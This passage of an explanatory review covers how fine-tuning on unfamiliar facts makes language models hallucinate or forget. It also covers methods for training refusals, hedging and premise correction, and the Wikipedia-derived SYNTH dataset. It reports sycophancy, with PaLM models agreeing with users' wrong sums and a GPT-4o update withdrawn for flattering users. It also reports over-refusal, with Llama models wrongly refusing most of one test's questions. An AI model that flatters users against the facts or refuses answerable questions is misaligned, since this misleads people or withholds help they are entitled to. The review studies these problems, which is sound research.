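where r² is the average squared overlap, d is the length of the lists, and m is the lead that the right answer had over its closest rival. A hundred times as many facts would disturb the memory ten times as much, and a tenth of the overlap would cancel this out. Facts with a small lead are the easiest to lose, which may be why the maybe-known facts suffered most. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much each one causes.

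The experiment is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, since a million random identifiers also use capacity, but it is weaker evidence against the behavioral one. The identifiers look nothing like place names, so a model could learn to guess about them without guessing more about real places. The test also covers only facts that the model had known, so it would not detect an increase in guessing about facts it never knew. Zucchet and colleagues observed that kind of guessing in experiments on invented biographies, where models became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals. Interference and a habit of guessing probably both contribute.

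### Losing sight of the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied which words a model uses when it answers. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. In continued pretraining, they trained a model on many rewordings of the biographies of 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and tested it on known people who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions.

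When every training question about one attribute, such as field of study, concerned people the model did not know, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. It also got worse at the other attributes and at real questions from Wikidata. A small number of unknown facts did much more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. Adding a batch of questions about an entirely new kind of fact is therefore riskier than adding the same number spread across familiar kinds.

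As accuracy fell, the model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. An earlier study by Ghosal and colleagues is consistent with this. *PRISM* (2026) summarizes that study as finding that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress the cues specific to a subject, so that the model gives generic but plausible answers even when it has the right one stored.

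Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, saves some known facts for the end of training. When they trained a model on unknown facts and then on a final batch of known ones, which made up 20% of the data, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was slightly higher on the Wikidata questions. Shuffling the same examples together worked much less well. Even a final batch of 5% helped considerably, including with kinds of fact that the batch didn't cover. These results concern facts the model knew beforehand, so developers using the method should also test whether the model retains the new facts after the final batch.

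Training on unknown facts also hurt performance on other tasks, mainly those with similar wording. Performance fell by 25.6% on the same task, 17–19% on tasks with similar wording, and 6–7% on tasks with different wording, almost regardless of whether the meaning was the same. But similar wording can't fully explain the forgetting, because Kaplan and colleagues used identical questions for realistic names and random identifiers, and only the realistic names caused much of it.

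### Training on the model's own claims

If unfamiliar facts cause the trouble, a developer could train a model on facts it already knows. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues tried this with longer answers. For each person, they took text from two sources, the opening of the person's Wikipedia article and ten biographies written by the model itself. They split the text into claims, filtered them, and had another model combine the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained, they used a refusal as the training example.

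Newman and colleagues compared two filters. One was an entailment checker, which kept the claims that the Wikipedia article supported. The other was a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They ran each claim through the model and recorded the activity in one of the middle layers at the claim's last word. The probe computes a weighted sum of the recorded values and converts it into a probability that the claim is true. They set the weights using claims about 250 other people, which the entailment checker had already compared with Wikipedia.

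The probe rejected more claims than the checker did, which left shorter answers, and the length of an answer affects its accuracy. To control for length, Newman and colleagues cut each person's training example to the same number of claims in every version, using the smallest number left by any combination of source and filter. They also trained a model on claims chosen at random from biographies it had written.

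These are the results for Mistral 7B on biographies of 932 new people:

| Training data | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference documents | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Reference documents, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, filtered against references | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
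| Own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on claims the probe selected gave the best result, even though Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of them. Training on the reference documents was hardly better than training on random claims from the model's own text. The random claims produced about half of the total gain, so much of the improvement came from writing less and declining more often.

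All the fine-tuned models became far less informative. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of about 18 supported and 44 unsupported claims per question for the untuned model, compared with about 6 supported and fewer than 2 unsupported for the model trained with the probe. This is much better for readers who can't check the claims, but readers who can check them lose two-thirds of the supported information. Some of the remaining answers also contain very little information, such as "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

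The probe's advantage over the checker was smaller elsewhere. When Llama 2 summarized plots, the probe gave 59.2% and the checker 59.1%. On short trivia questions, the checker did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Should models learn only what they already believe?

Newman and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate least when they believe the claims in their training data. The more recent *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) supports a version of this, tested on a general set of human-written instructions and answers. For each factual claim in an answer, a larger model wrote five questions, and the model to be trained answered each one twice before fine-tuning. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The larger model then rewrote the answers without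 the unknown claims.

To isolate the effect, they made three training sets in which all, half or none of the remaining factual claims were known. The sets used the same prompts, and each contained 302 refusals. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in biographies written by Qwen 3 4B after training on the all-known set, compared with 39.5% for the half-known set and 39.1% for the set with no known claims. The last two results are almost the same, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The model trained on the all-known set also declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the other two declined 13 and 4 respectively, so apparently only the first learned when to refuse.

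Training a model on its own text isn't enough to improve truthfulness without a filter. When Becker and colleagues replaced the answers to factual questions in the training data with the model's own, 34.0% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning taught the model the mistakes in its own text as well as the correct facts.

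A more serious problem is that these filters can't correct a confident error. Suppose a model confidently answers that the Skerrow lighthouse from the earlier example opened in 1894. The reference gives 1874, but the model never produces that answer, so Becker and colleagues' test would count the true date as unknown and remove it. The probe might also remove it, and might keep the wrong date if the model's own text included it. Training of this kind can make a model more careful about what it states, but the developer needs another method to correct what it has learned wrongly.

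It is also doubtful that the probe measures belief alone. Newman and colleagues trained it on the entailment checker's verdicts and used the same checker to grade the final answers, so the probe may partly have learned which kinds of claim the checker accepts. When the two filters disagreed, the probe favored shorter and vaguer claims, such as "Raumer published books", which are hard to get wrong. The labels still came from reference documents, though the method needs fewer of them than training on them directly does.

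Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on true facts it recalls only some of the time is more useful than training it on its firm beliefs, because their model gained most from such facts. To find them, a developer needs a reference to check that a fact is true and a test of the model to check that it recalls the fact only sometimes. This approach doesn't help with a subject the model knows nothing about. Newman and colleagues point out that, in that case, their own method might teach the model to decline every question.

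### Why teaching facts at scale can still work

These results seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who used Active Reading to teach a model obscure facts from all of Wikipedia and tripled its score on SimpleQA. Part of the explanation is that Lin and colleagues tested the facts they were teaching, while Gekhman, Kaplan and Dang and their colleagues tested facts that the model had known before. A model can gain thousands of new facts and lose some old ones, and each kind of test would measure only one of these changes.

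The small gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA don't show whether the model kept what it had learned from other sources, because Wikipedia probably contains the answers to most of those questions too.

The studies also differed in training stage and variety of text. Kaplan and colleagues repeated each new fact as the same question with a short answer during fine-tuning. Newman and colleagues repeated a single reference text for each person. Lin and colleagues used continued pretraining on many different documents about each subject. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies showed that varied text helps a model connect a fact with the right name, and Dang and colleagues found that models lose this connection when fine-tuned on unknown facts. Variety might plausibly protect old facts too, but none of these experiments tests that separately.

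Including material the model already knows also matters, though a little may not be enough. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training examples were known facts, and the model still forgot others. In Lin and colleagues' largest runs, about half the data was ordinary pretraining text, which covers far more of what a model knows than 8,000 questions can. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts more forgetting at higher learning rates, which may explain why Lin and colleagues, who used a higher rate, needed so much pretraining text.

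Dang and colleagues' experiment offers the most direct way to reconcile the findings, because its "known" people were also invented. The model first learned about them from reworded biographies in continued pretraining, and fine-tuning it on questions about them was the harmless baseline. Fine-tuning on questions about invented people whose biographies it had not been trained on was harmful. A developer with new facts to teach can follow the same order by first training the model on varied documents mixed with plenty of ordinary text, then testing which facts it can recall, and using those for the fine-tuning questions.

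## Examples that teach doubt, refusal and correction

Testing which facts a model can recall also reveals facts it gets wrong every time. Developers can use these failures to write examples in which the best reply declines to answer, leaves out doubtful details or corrects a mistake in the user's question.

### Why answerable questions teach guessing

When a model writes questions about a passage, the passage nearly always contains the answers. A model fine-tuned on thousands of these questions is trained only on confident answers and never on "I don't know". Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that this teaches a model to guess.

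Their own evidence for this is mixed. They gave three small models questions that contradicted common sense or mentioned made-up concepts, and told the models they could refuse. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model refused 5–28% of the questions before ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the test set, and 2–12% afterward. A 3-billion-parameter model also refused less often after fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model refused more often, rising from 2–17% to 18–35%. All three still answered most of the questions.

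### The Llama 3 method

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes an early way to generate refusals at scale. Meta's principle was that the later stages of training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The method has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
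3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times.
4. Have Llama 3 judge each answer against the passage.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training answer.

Suppose the passage is the invented one about the Skerrow lighthouse and the question is "Who designed the Skerrow lighthouse?" Of the model's eight answers, four name Thomas Hale, three name James Orr, and one is "an engineer of the period". The passage names Ada Renwick, so seven answers are informative and wrong, and the eighth is too vague to be useful or misleading. The new training example pairs the question with a reply such as "I don't know who designed the Skerrow lighthouse."

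For a second question, about when the lamp switched to electricity, the model gives the right year in five of eight tries. This question gets no refusal example because the model can sometimes recall the answer. Meta doesn't state how many answers it sampled or how many had to be wrong, although that cutoff largely determines how cautious the trained model becomes.

The method depends on the passage being accurate. If the passage has the wrong opening year and the model consistently gives the true one, the model learns to refuse a question it could answer correctly. Meta also collected a small set of labeled examples on sensitive topics, because the pretraining data often contains contradictory or false statements about those topics.

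Teaching a refusal also risks giving up on a fact too early. The model has already read the passage, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often store facts they can't recall. For an important fact, it makes more sense to try varied restatements first and teach a refusal only if those fail.

### R-Tuning and Phi-4

R-Tuning tests the model on each training question only once. It keeps the correct answer in the training example and adds "I am sure" if the model got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it didn't. A single try is a noisy test, since a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time still has a 40% chance of being labelled "I am unsure". The method also trains the model on answers it couldn't give, which Gekhman and colleagues found can damage its existing knowledge.

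After this training, the three models refused 87–99% of the unanswerable questions. The test sets contained no questions that a model should answer, so one that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on a more elaborate set of examples. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that without them the model almost never admitted ignorance, and would invent somebody when asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player. Microsoft's researchers ran the model several times on trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a refusal, an impossible version of the question and a refusal of that version. The impossible version of a question about crossing the Atlantic could replace Amelia Earhart with "Edgar Greenwood".

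The fine-tuning examples gave the correct answer where the model was usually right and a refusal where it was usually wrong or the question was impossible. The researchers also made preference pairs for DPO, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. If the model sometimes answered a question correctly, they ranked the correct answer above the refusal. If it sometimes answered wrongly, they ranked the refusal above the wrong answer. For questions with both outcomes, the pairs ranked a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. This ranking suits half-remembered facts better than a single label of "sure" or "unsure".

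As this training went on, Phi-4 left more SimpleQA questions unanswered, but its F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the report's hypothetical example, a model that always guesses gets 6% right and 94% wrong. After refusal training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the rest. Its F1 score falls from 6% to slightly under 6%, even though it gives far fewer wrong answers. Phi-4 still sometimes invented a biography when asked about a plausible name.

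### When an answer is worth giving

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above L/(1 + L), or 75% when L is 3.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent rule that may be easier to understand. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, so the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

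Two OpenAI models show how much the penalty matters. In a September 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of SimpleQA questions right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. Applying the rule to these results gives the following scores per 100 questions:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Declining everything |
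|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9 | −13.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points. The post doesn't describe the training behind the change, so it isn't clear how much of it came from synthetic refusals. Neither model was told about any penalty, and both might have answered differently if they had been. Kalai and colleagues (2026) report that the newer model becomes the more accurate of the two when the question states the scoring rule.

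Accuracy scores also discourage developers from using methods that reduce errors. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so each would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

### The cost of refusing too much

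The last column of the table illustrates the main objection to teaching refusal. When a wrong answer loses a full point, a useless program that replies "I don't know" to everything outscores both models because it never states a falsehood.

Some real models refuse too often. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that in one of its tests, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 83% of the questions, the much larger 405B version refused 57%, and GPT-4o refused 4%. When the 405B model did answer, it hallucinated 27% of the time, so it gave a good answer to roughly 32 of every 100 questions and a false one to 12. Meta developed its refusal method for this family of Llama models, though other parts of their training may also have made them cautious.

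In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, not the R-Tuning team) made the comparison fairer by measuring error rates at the same share of questions answered. They point out that a model answering 5% of questions with 99% accuracy isn't necessarily better at judging its own knowledge than one answering 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might do just as well if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

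One study trained three open models of 7–8 billion parameters with R-Tuning and compared them with the original models plus a filter, which samples several answers and withholds the reply if their meanings differ too much. When both methods answered the same share of questions, 29.0% of the R-Tuning answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% for the filter. The share of questions that the R-Tuning models answered also ranged from 15% in one test to 74% in another, and a developer can't adjust this after training.

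TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, had an error rate of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the filter. But it was no better at choosing what to decline. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions declined under TruthRL and 84.6% of those declined under the filter. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

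Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to be accurate and added a filter afterwards. The best version, which used a probe of the model's internal activity, got 26.0% wrong. That was slightly better than TruthRL on average, although TruthRL did slightly better on the two models that weren't built for reasoning. A developer can also make the filter stricter for medical questions than for pub quizzes. By contrast, changing TruthRL's reward for refusals moved the share of questions answered by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

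These results weaken the case for putting refusals in the training data when a company runs the model itself and can filter its answers. They matter less for models that people download and run themselves, because most users won't add a filter. Larger models may also be easier to steer. For instance, Epoch AI's instruction to guess nearly eliminated refusals on SimpleQA Verified.

### Saying less instead of refusing

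A model can be sure of ten facts in a biography and unsure of five, so refusing to write it would also withhold the ten. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to leave out doubtful facts depending on how accurate the user wants the answer to be.

Mistral 7B, a small open model, first wrote a biography. GPT-4 split it into atomic claims, and Mistral judged whether each was true or false. The probability Mistral gave to "True" served as its confidence in the claim. Claims were then removed, starting with those with the lowest confidence, until Wikipedia supported the requested share of those that remained. GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into a paragraph.

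Here is an invented example with five claims:

| Claim | Model's confidence | Supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | Yes |
| B | 0.92 | Yes |
| C | 0.80 | No |
| D | 0.55 | Yes |
| E | 0.40 | No |

At the start, 60% of the claims have support. Removing E raises this to 75%, which is enough for a target of 70%. Reaching a target of 80% requires removing D and then C, which leaves only A and B. D is true, but it is removed because the model was more confident in C, which is false.

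Gong and colleagues made 3,302 training examples in this way and tested the model on 183 other people. The table shows the percentage of biographies that reached the requested accuracy:

| Method | 80% accurate | 90% accurate | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Training helped, but the instruction alone didn't. At the 80% target, the gain over no instruction was only about five biographies, which could be chance. The gain was largest at the 100% target, yet more than three-quarters of the biographies still missed it. The trained model met the 100% target more often than the 90% target, probably because it wrote much shorter biographies when asked for complete accuracy.

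The trained model also made somewhat more claims, true and false combined, than the untrained one at a similar level of accuracy. Gong and colleagues tested only one 7B model writing English biographies, and they used the same automatic score to build the training data and grade the results. The experiment shows that a model can learn to respond to a requested level of accuracy, but it does not yet show that users can rely on the model to meet that level.

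A model could instead keep a doubtful claim and mark it as doubtful. SYNTH, a training set generated from Wikipedia, includes markers of certainty for this purpose. Without special training, a model's hedges aren't very informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones.

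### Questions with a false premise

Some questions have no right answer because they assume something untrue. If a user asks when Ada Renwick designed the lighthouse at Port Lorne, "I don't know" is better than an invented year, but it leaves the user believing that there was such a lighthouse. A better reply explains that Renwick planned the harbor at Port Lorne and designed the lighthouse at Skerrow.

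Reference texts are well suited to generating corrections of false premises. A model can swap one detail in a question to make its premise false, then use the text to explain the error. GPT-4o altered questions this way for Phi-4, but those examples only taught refusal. The developer also has to include similar questions with true premises. Otherwise the trained model may learn to object to any question about an unfamiliar subject, or to begin its answers with "No".

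Systems that look up documents face a related problem when the search finds the wrong passage. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) describes a question-answering system for product manuals. Its developers took 100 training questions, replaced the correct passage with a random one, and had Llama 3 write the reply. In one example, the question was how to select "Dynamic mode" and the passage was about video compression. Llama 3 apologized that it couldn't find anything about selecting that mode in the section provided. The user learns from this reply that the system understood the question and that the answer may be elsewhere in the manual.

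Training models to reason at length can make them worse at declining to answer when they should. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with false premises, missing details, unknown answers and similar problems. Training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, and the drop occurred even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often answer unsolvable ones anyway. If so, training examples need only teach these models to point out the fault, not to detect it.

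More recent tests show that models still handle questions with missing details poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* examined 471 answers to questions that didn't make clear what they referred to. Only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

### Users who press a wrong view

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models agreed with plainly wrong sums when the user did, but rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion. Since the models could identify the errors, this was a failure of honesty.

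To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues took claims with known labels from public datasets and attached opinions from invented users. The opinions were unrelated to whether the claims were true, so a model could only do well by ignoring them. They kept only claims that the model already judged correctly without seeing a user's opinion, to avoid training it to contradict users about things it didn't know. A short round of fine-tuning on this data made the model less sycophantic on new prompts.

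The experiment tested responses to single messages, which is easier than holding a position while someone repeats the objection. It also didn't test whether the effect survives further training, and it might not. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and later explained that a new reward based on users' ratings had weakened the training that limited sycophancy. This shows that later training can bring the problem back, although it wasn't a test of Wei and colleagues' data.

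Reference texts could support longer exercises, such as a conversation in which a simulated user insists three times that the Skerrow lamp burned oil until 1913, while the model politely keeps to 1931 and explains why. The set should also include conversations in which the model starts with the wrong year and the user corrects it, because a model trained only on conversations with mistaken users could learn to be stubborn instead of truthful.

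### Whether refusal carries over to new subjects

Developers can't write refusals for every subject, so the training has to work on questions unlike the examples. The original *R-Tuning* experiments held back half the subjects in two datasets and measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On the unseen subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. The advantage was large for the 13B model, which scored 77.3 out of 100 on one dataset with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but small or absent for the smaller models.

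*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better results from reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model. The model learned to decline unanswerable questions and to explain what was wrong or missing. It improved at both in most of the eight areas tested, including general-knowledge questions unlike its training data, and lost little accuracy on answerable questions.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which learned abstention carried over poorly between subjects and models, and later fine-tuning eroded it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a partial explanation. It reports that, in two small models, overlapping but different patterns of activity control refusals of ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. Examples about obscure facts may therefore help only a little with ambiguous questions.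 A developer who wants a model to handle both probably needs examples of both, followed by a test after the last stage of training.

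## Models trained almost entirely on text generated from Wikipedia

Most of the experiments described so far began with a model already trained on web text, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from the synthetic examples. The French AI company Pleias and several universities avoided this problem by training models from scratch on text generated almost entirely from Wikipedia. Their dataset, SYNTH, combines varied restatements, written reasoning and refusals. Pleias released a first version in November 2025, and *It's All Training* (September 2026) describes the work in full.

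### Synthetic textbooks before SYNTH

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. Apart from 6 billion tokens of code, all of its training data was synthetic, including about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like writing on 20,000 topics. The prompts included samples of web text, but only to make the output more varied, so the facts in the synthetic text came largely from the generating model's memory. Phi-1.5 did about as well as models five times its size on tests of common sense and language. Li and colleagues list hallucination among its faults, but none of their benchmarks measured how often the model hallucinated.

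The AI company Hugging Face released Cosmopedia, an open dataset, in 2024. According to IndiaAI's *Cosmopedia redefining the synthetic data landscape with the largest open dataset*, it has 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles, and draws on large collections of web pages. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) describes a Chinese version that starts from 5.6 million entries in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, along with technical blogs and a question-and-answer site, because its makers found web pages too full of advertising.

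By the end of 2024, Microsoft had resumed using web text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes a 13-billion-parameter test model trained only on synthetic data. It beat the company's previous model on most tests, especially programming, but scored 14.8 points lower on the trivia test TriviaQA. When half the data was rewritten web pages, the gap was only 7.7 points. The report also found that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, and that minor errors in a source could badly degrade the text generated from it.

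Later comparisons also favored rewriting real documents. *BeyondWeb* reports better results from rewritten web text than from Cosmopedia, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found signs of model collapse with textbook-style data but not with rephrased text. SYNTH is fully synthetic, like phi-1.5's textbooks, but its factual examples start from specific passages.

### From 58,698 articles to 80 billion tokens

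Wikipedia's volunteers maintain lists of "vital" articles, the subjects they think every encyclopedia should cover. The longest list has about 50,000 articles. SYNTH uses every section of the top 10,000 but only the opening summary of the rest.

Pleias added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry after testing early versions and finding gaps. This is a sensible way to build a general-purpose model, but it means test results influenced the choice of texts. Wikipedia's vital articles also reflect the interests of English-speaking contributors.

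Pleias found that a single large model kept producing similarly worded questions, even with rotating instructions. Pleias therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write several thousand examples of each task and used them to fine-tune smaller models, including one that writes questions and another that writes answers. The invented passage about the Skerrow lighthouse can illustrate how they work. In it, the lighthouse opened in 1874, and its designer had earlier planned the harbor at Port Lorne.

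1. **Constraints.** A program randomly picks the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of user, the language, the style and the kind of reply it calls for. Suppose it picks a simple comparison, asked in English by an informal reader, with a definite answer.
2. **Question.** The question model reads the passage and writes, "Which did Ada Renwick work on first, the Skerrow lighthouse or the harbor at Port Lorne?"
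3. **Neighbor.** A search program finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the collection. Here it might be one about Port Lorne, which gives 1868 as the year the harbor opened.
4. **Reasoning and answer.** The answer model receives the question and both passages. It writes a short reasoning trace, perhaps "Renwick: harbor, then lighthouse (high confidence). Harbor 1868, lighthouse 1874 (high confidence). Therefore harbor first." It then writes the answer, "The harbor, which opened in 1868, six years before the lighthouse."

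The neighboring passage includes a date that the first passage doesn't, so the example connects facts from two articles, much as EntiGraph connects facts within a document.

The process produces 100 questions for each passage. On average, 80 have a definite answer, 10 call for a negative reply, 5 are absurd and 5 are ambiguous. The last three kinds teach the model to refuse, correct the user or hedge. For instance, if a user asks when the Skerrow lamp changed from gas to electricity, the model should reply that the lamp burned oil, not gas.

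The traces use symbols instead of phrases such as "I am fairly sure". According to Pleias' *Baguettotron* page, which documents one of the models, a filled circle means high confidence, a half-filled circle medium and an empty circle low. Other symbols show whether a claim is unverified, has one source or has several independent ones. The distinction between one source and several independent ones is hard to take literally, because the answer model usually sees two passages from the same encyclopedia.

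*SYNTH* (2025), the announcement of the first release, calls this process "backreasoning" because the answer model is given the information but writes as though it were still working it out. The symbols therefore can't reflect what the trained model will recall. For Llama 3, Meta instead tested the trained model on each question before writing a refusal. Pleias couldn't do this because it was training its models from scratch.

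SYNTH also covers answering questions from supplied documents, arithmetic, translation, creative writing and cooking. It has 78 million examples and almost 80 billion tokens, about a thousand times as much text as the source passages. That is more than a million tokens per article, compared with about 170,000 when Lin and colleagues applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia.

### Whether the examples are faithful to their passages

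The *SYNTH* announcement claims that every factual assertion in the generated data can be traced to an encyclopedia. *It's All Training* makes a similar claim and criticizes EntiGraph and Active Reading for lacking a fact-checking step. But giving the answer model two passages doesn't guarantee that it will use only what they say or combine them correctly.

The announcement mentions checks for only some parts of the process, such as arithmetic. Neither account reports what share of the factual examples are supported by their source passages. SYNTH may well be more faithful than EntiGraph's output, but nobody has shown this.

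*It's All Training* compares SYNTH with other datasets using two automatic raters. One of them gave SYNTH an average of 2.23 out of 5 for educational value, compared with 1.64 for text taken directly from Wikipedia. This rater scores text without access to the source passage, so a clear explanation with the wrong date could still score well.

Other researchers could do the missing check by comparing a few thousand examples with the original passages, since Pleias has published the dataset and says that it attributes every text to its source. Reproducing the dataset would be harder because Pleias hasn't released the code that generates it. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, found no training code either.

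### Precision on subjects from the training data

Pleias used SYNTH to train four models with 56 million, 350 million, 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only about 1 billion of its parameters for each token. None of the models had a separate fine-tuning stage.

The researchers tested the models by asking "What do you know about...?" for 500 subjects from the seed articles. Another model compared the claims in the answers with Wikipedia. The table gives factual precision and the stricter score, which counts undecided claims as wrong.

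| Model | Training tokens | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Factual precision | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH 56M | 180 billion | 16.3% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 trillion | 26.0% | 16.0% | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| SYNTH 350M | 200 billion | 32.4% | 17.3% | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 5 trillion | 27.3% | 8.0% | 77.4% | 29.5% |
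| SYNTH 600M | 158 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| OLMoE (7B) | 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE (16B) | 2 trillion | 36.9% | 7.6% | 82.9% | 38.3% |
| SYNTH 13B | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 81.7% | 46.3% |

The 600M model had much higher precision than Qwen3-0.6B, which has about the same number of parameters and was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. It also slightly outscored Phi-4-mini, a model six times its size.

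The summary in *It's All Training* overstates the results, though, when it says the SYNTH models have the highest precision in every size group. Among the largest models, both rivals scored about a point higher. That difference is within the margin of error, so it would be fairer to call precision a tie and the stricter score a clear lead for SYNTH. The smallest model, at 56M, had no competitor in its group, and more of its claims were contradicted by Wikipedia than supported by it.

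The test also favors the SYNTH models because all 500 subjects come from the Wikipedia articles used to train them. The other models were probably trained on Wikipedia too, but as a small part of a much larger collection. Two appendices differ on whether the grader compared claims with the full article or only with the passages used for training. If it used only the passages, another model could have lost points on the stricter score for a true claim that appears later in the article.

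Even on these subjects, 11% of the 600M model's claims contradicted Wikipedia, and Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted another 47%. Some of that 47% may be details that the answer model added to the examples, which is another reason to check the examples.

The comparison of training tokens also leaves out much of the computation. Gemini and the smaller generating models had already learned from large amounts of other text, and generating SYNTH took a lot of computing time. Including its share of that time, the 600M model took 2,379 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 945 hours for a model of the same size trained directly on Wikipedia. The gap would shrink if more developers trained models on the published data.

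### Subjects outside the training data

A model could get high precision by making safe, general claims about everything. To test for this, the researchers asked the 13B model and OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about the same number of parameters per token, about 600 subjects that weren't among the seeds. They took the subjects from Wikipedia's "good articles", which have passed volunteer review, and matched them to the original 500 on page views and the share of subjects that are people. Precision here covers only the questions each model tried to answer.

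| Subjects | SYNTH 13B declined | SYNTH 13B precision | OLMoE declined | OLMoE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from the seed articles | 19.8% | 81.8% | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| 600 outside the seeds | 66.8% | 61.7% | 7.2% | 81.1% |
| 302 of the 600, never named in SYNTH | 74.2% | 55.2% | 11.9% | 77.5% |

The SYNTH model's precision fell by 20 points on the new subjects, so its earlier score can't have come from safe generalities. It also declined to answer more than three times as often, which suggests that it can partly distinguish the subjects it was trained on from those it wasn't. But when it did answer questions about the new subjects, more than a third of the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted were contradicted. The model also declined to answer about a fifth of the questions about subjects it was trained on.

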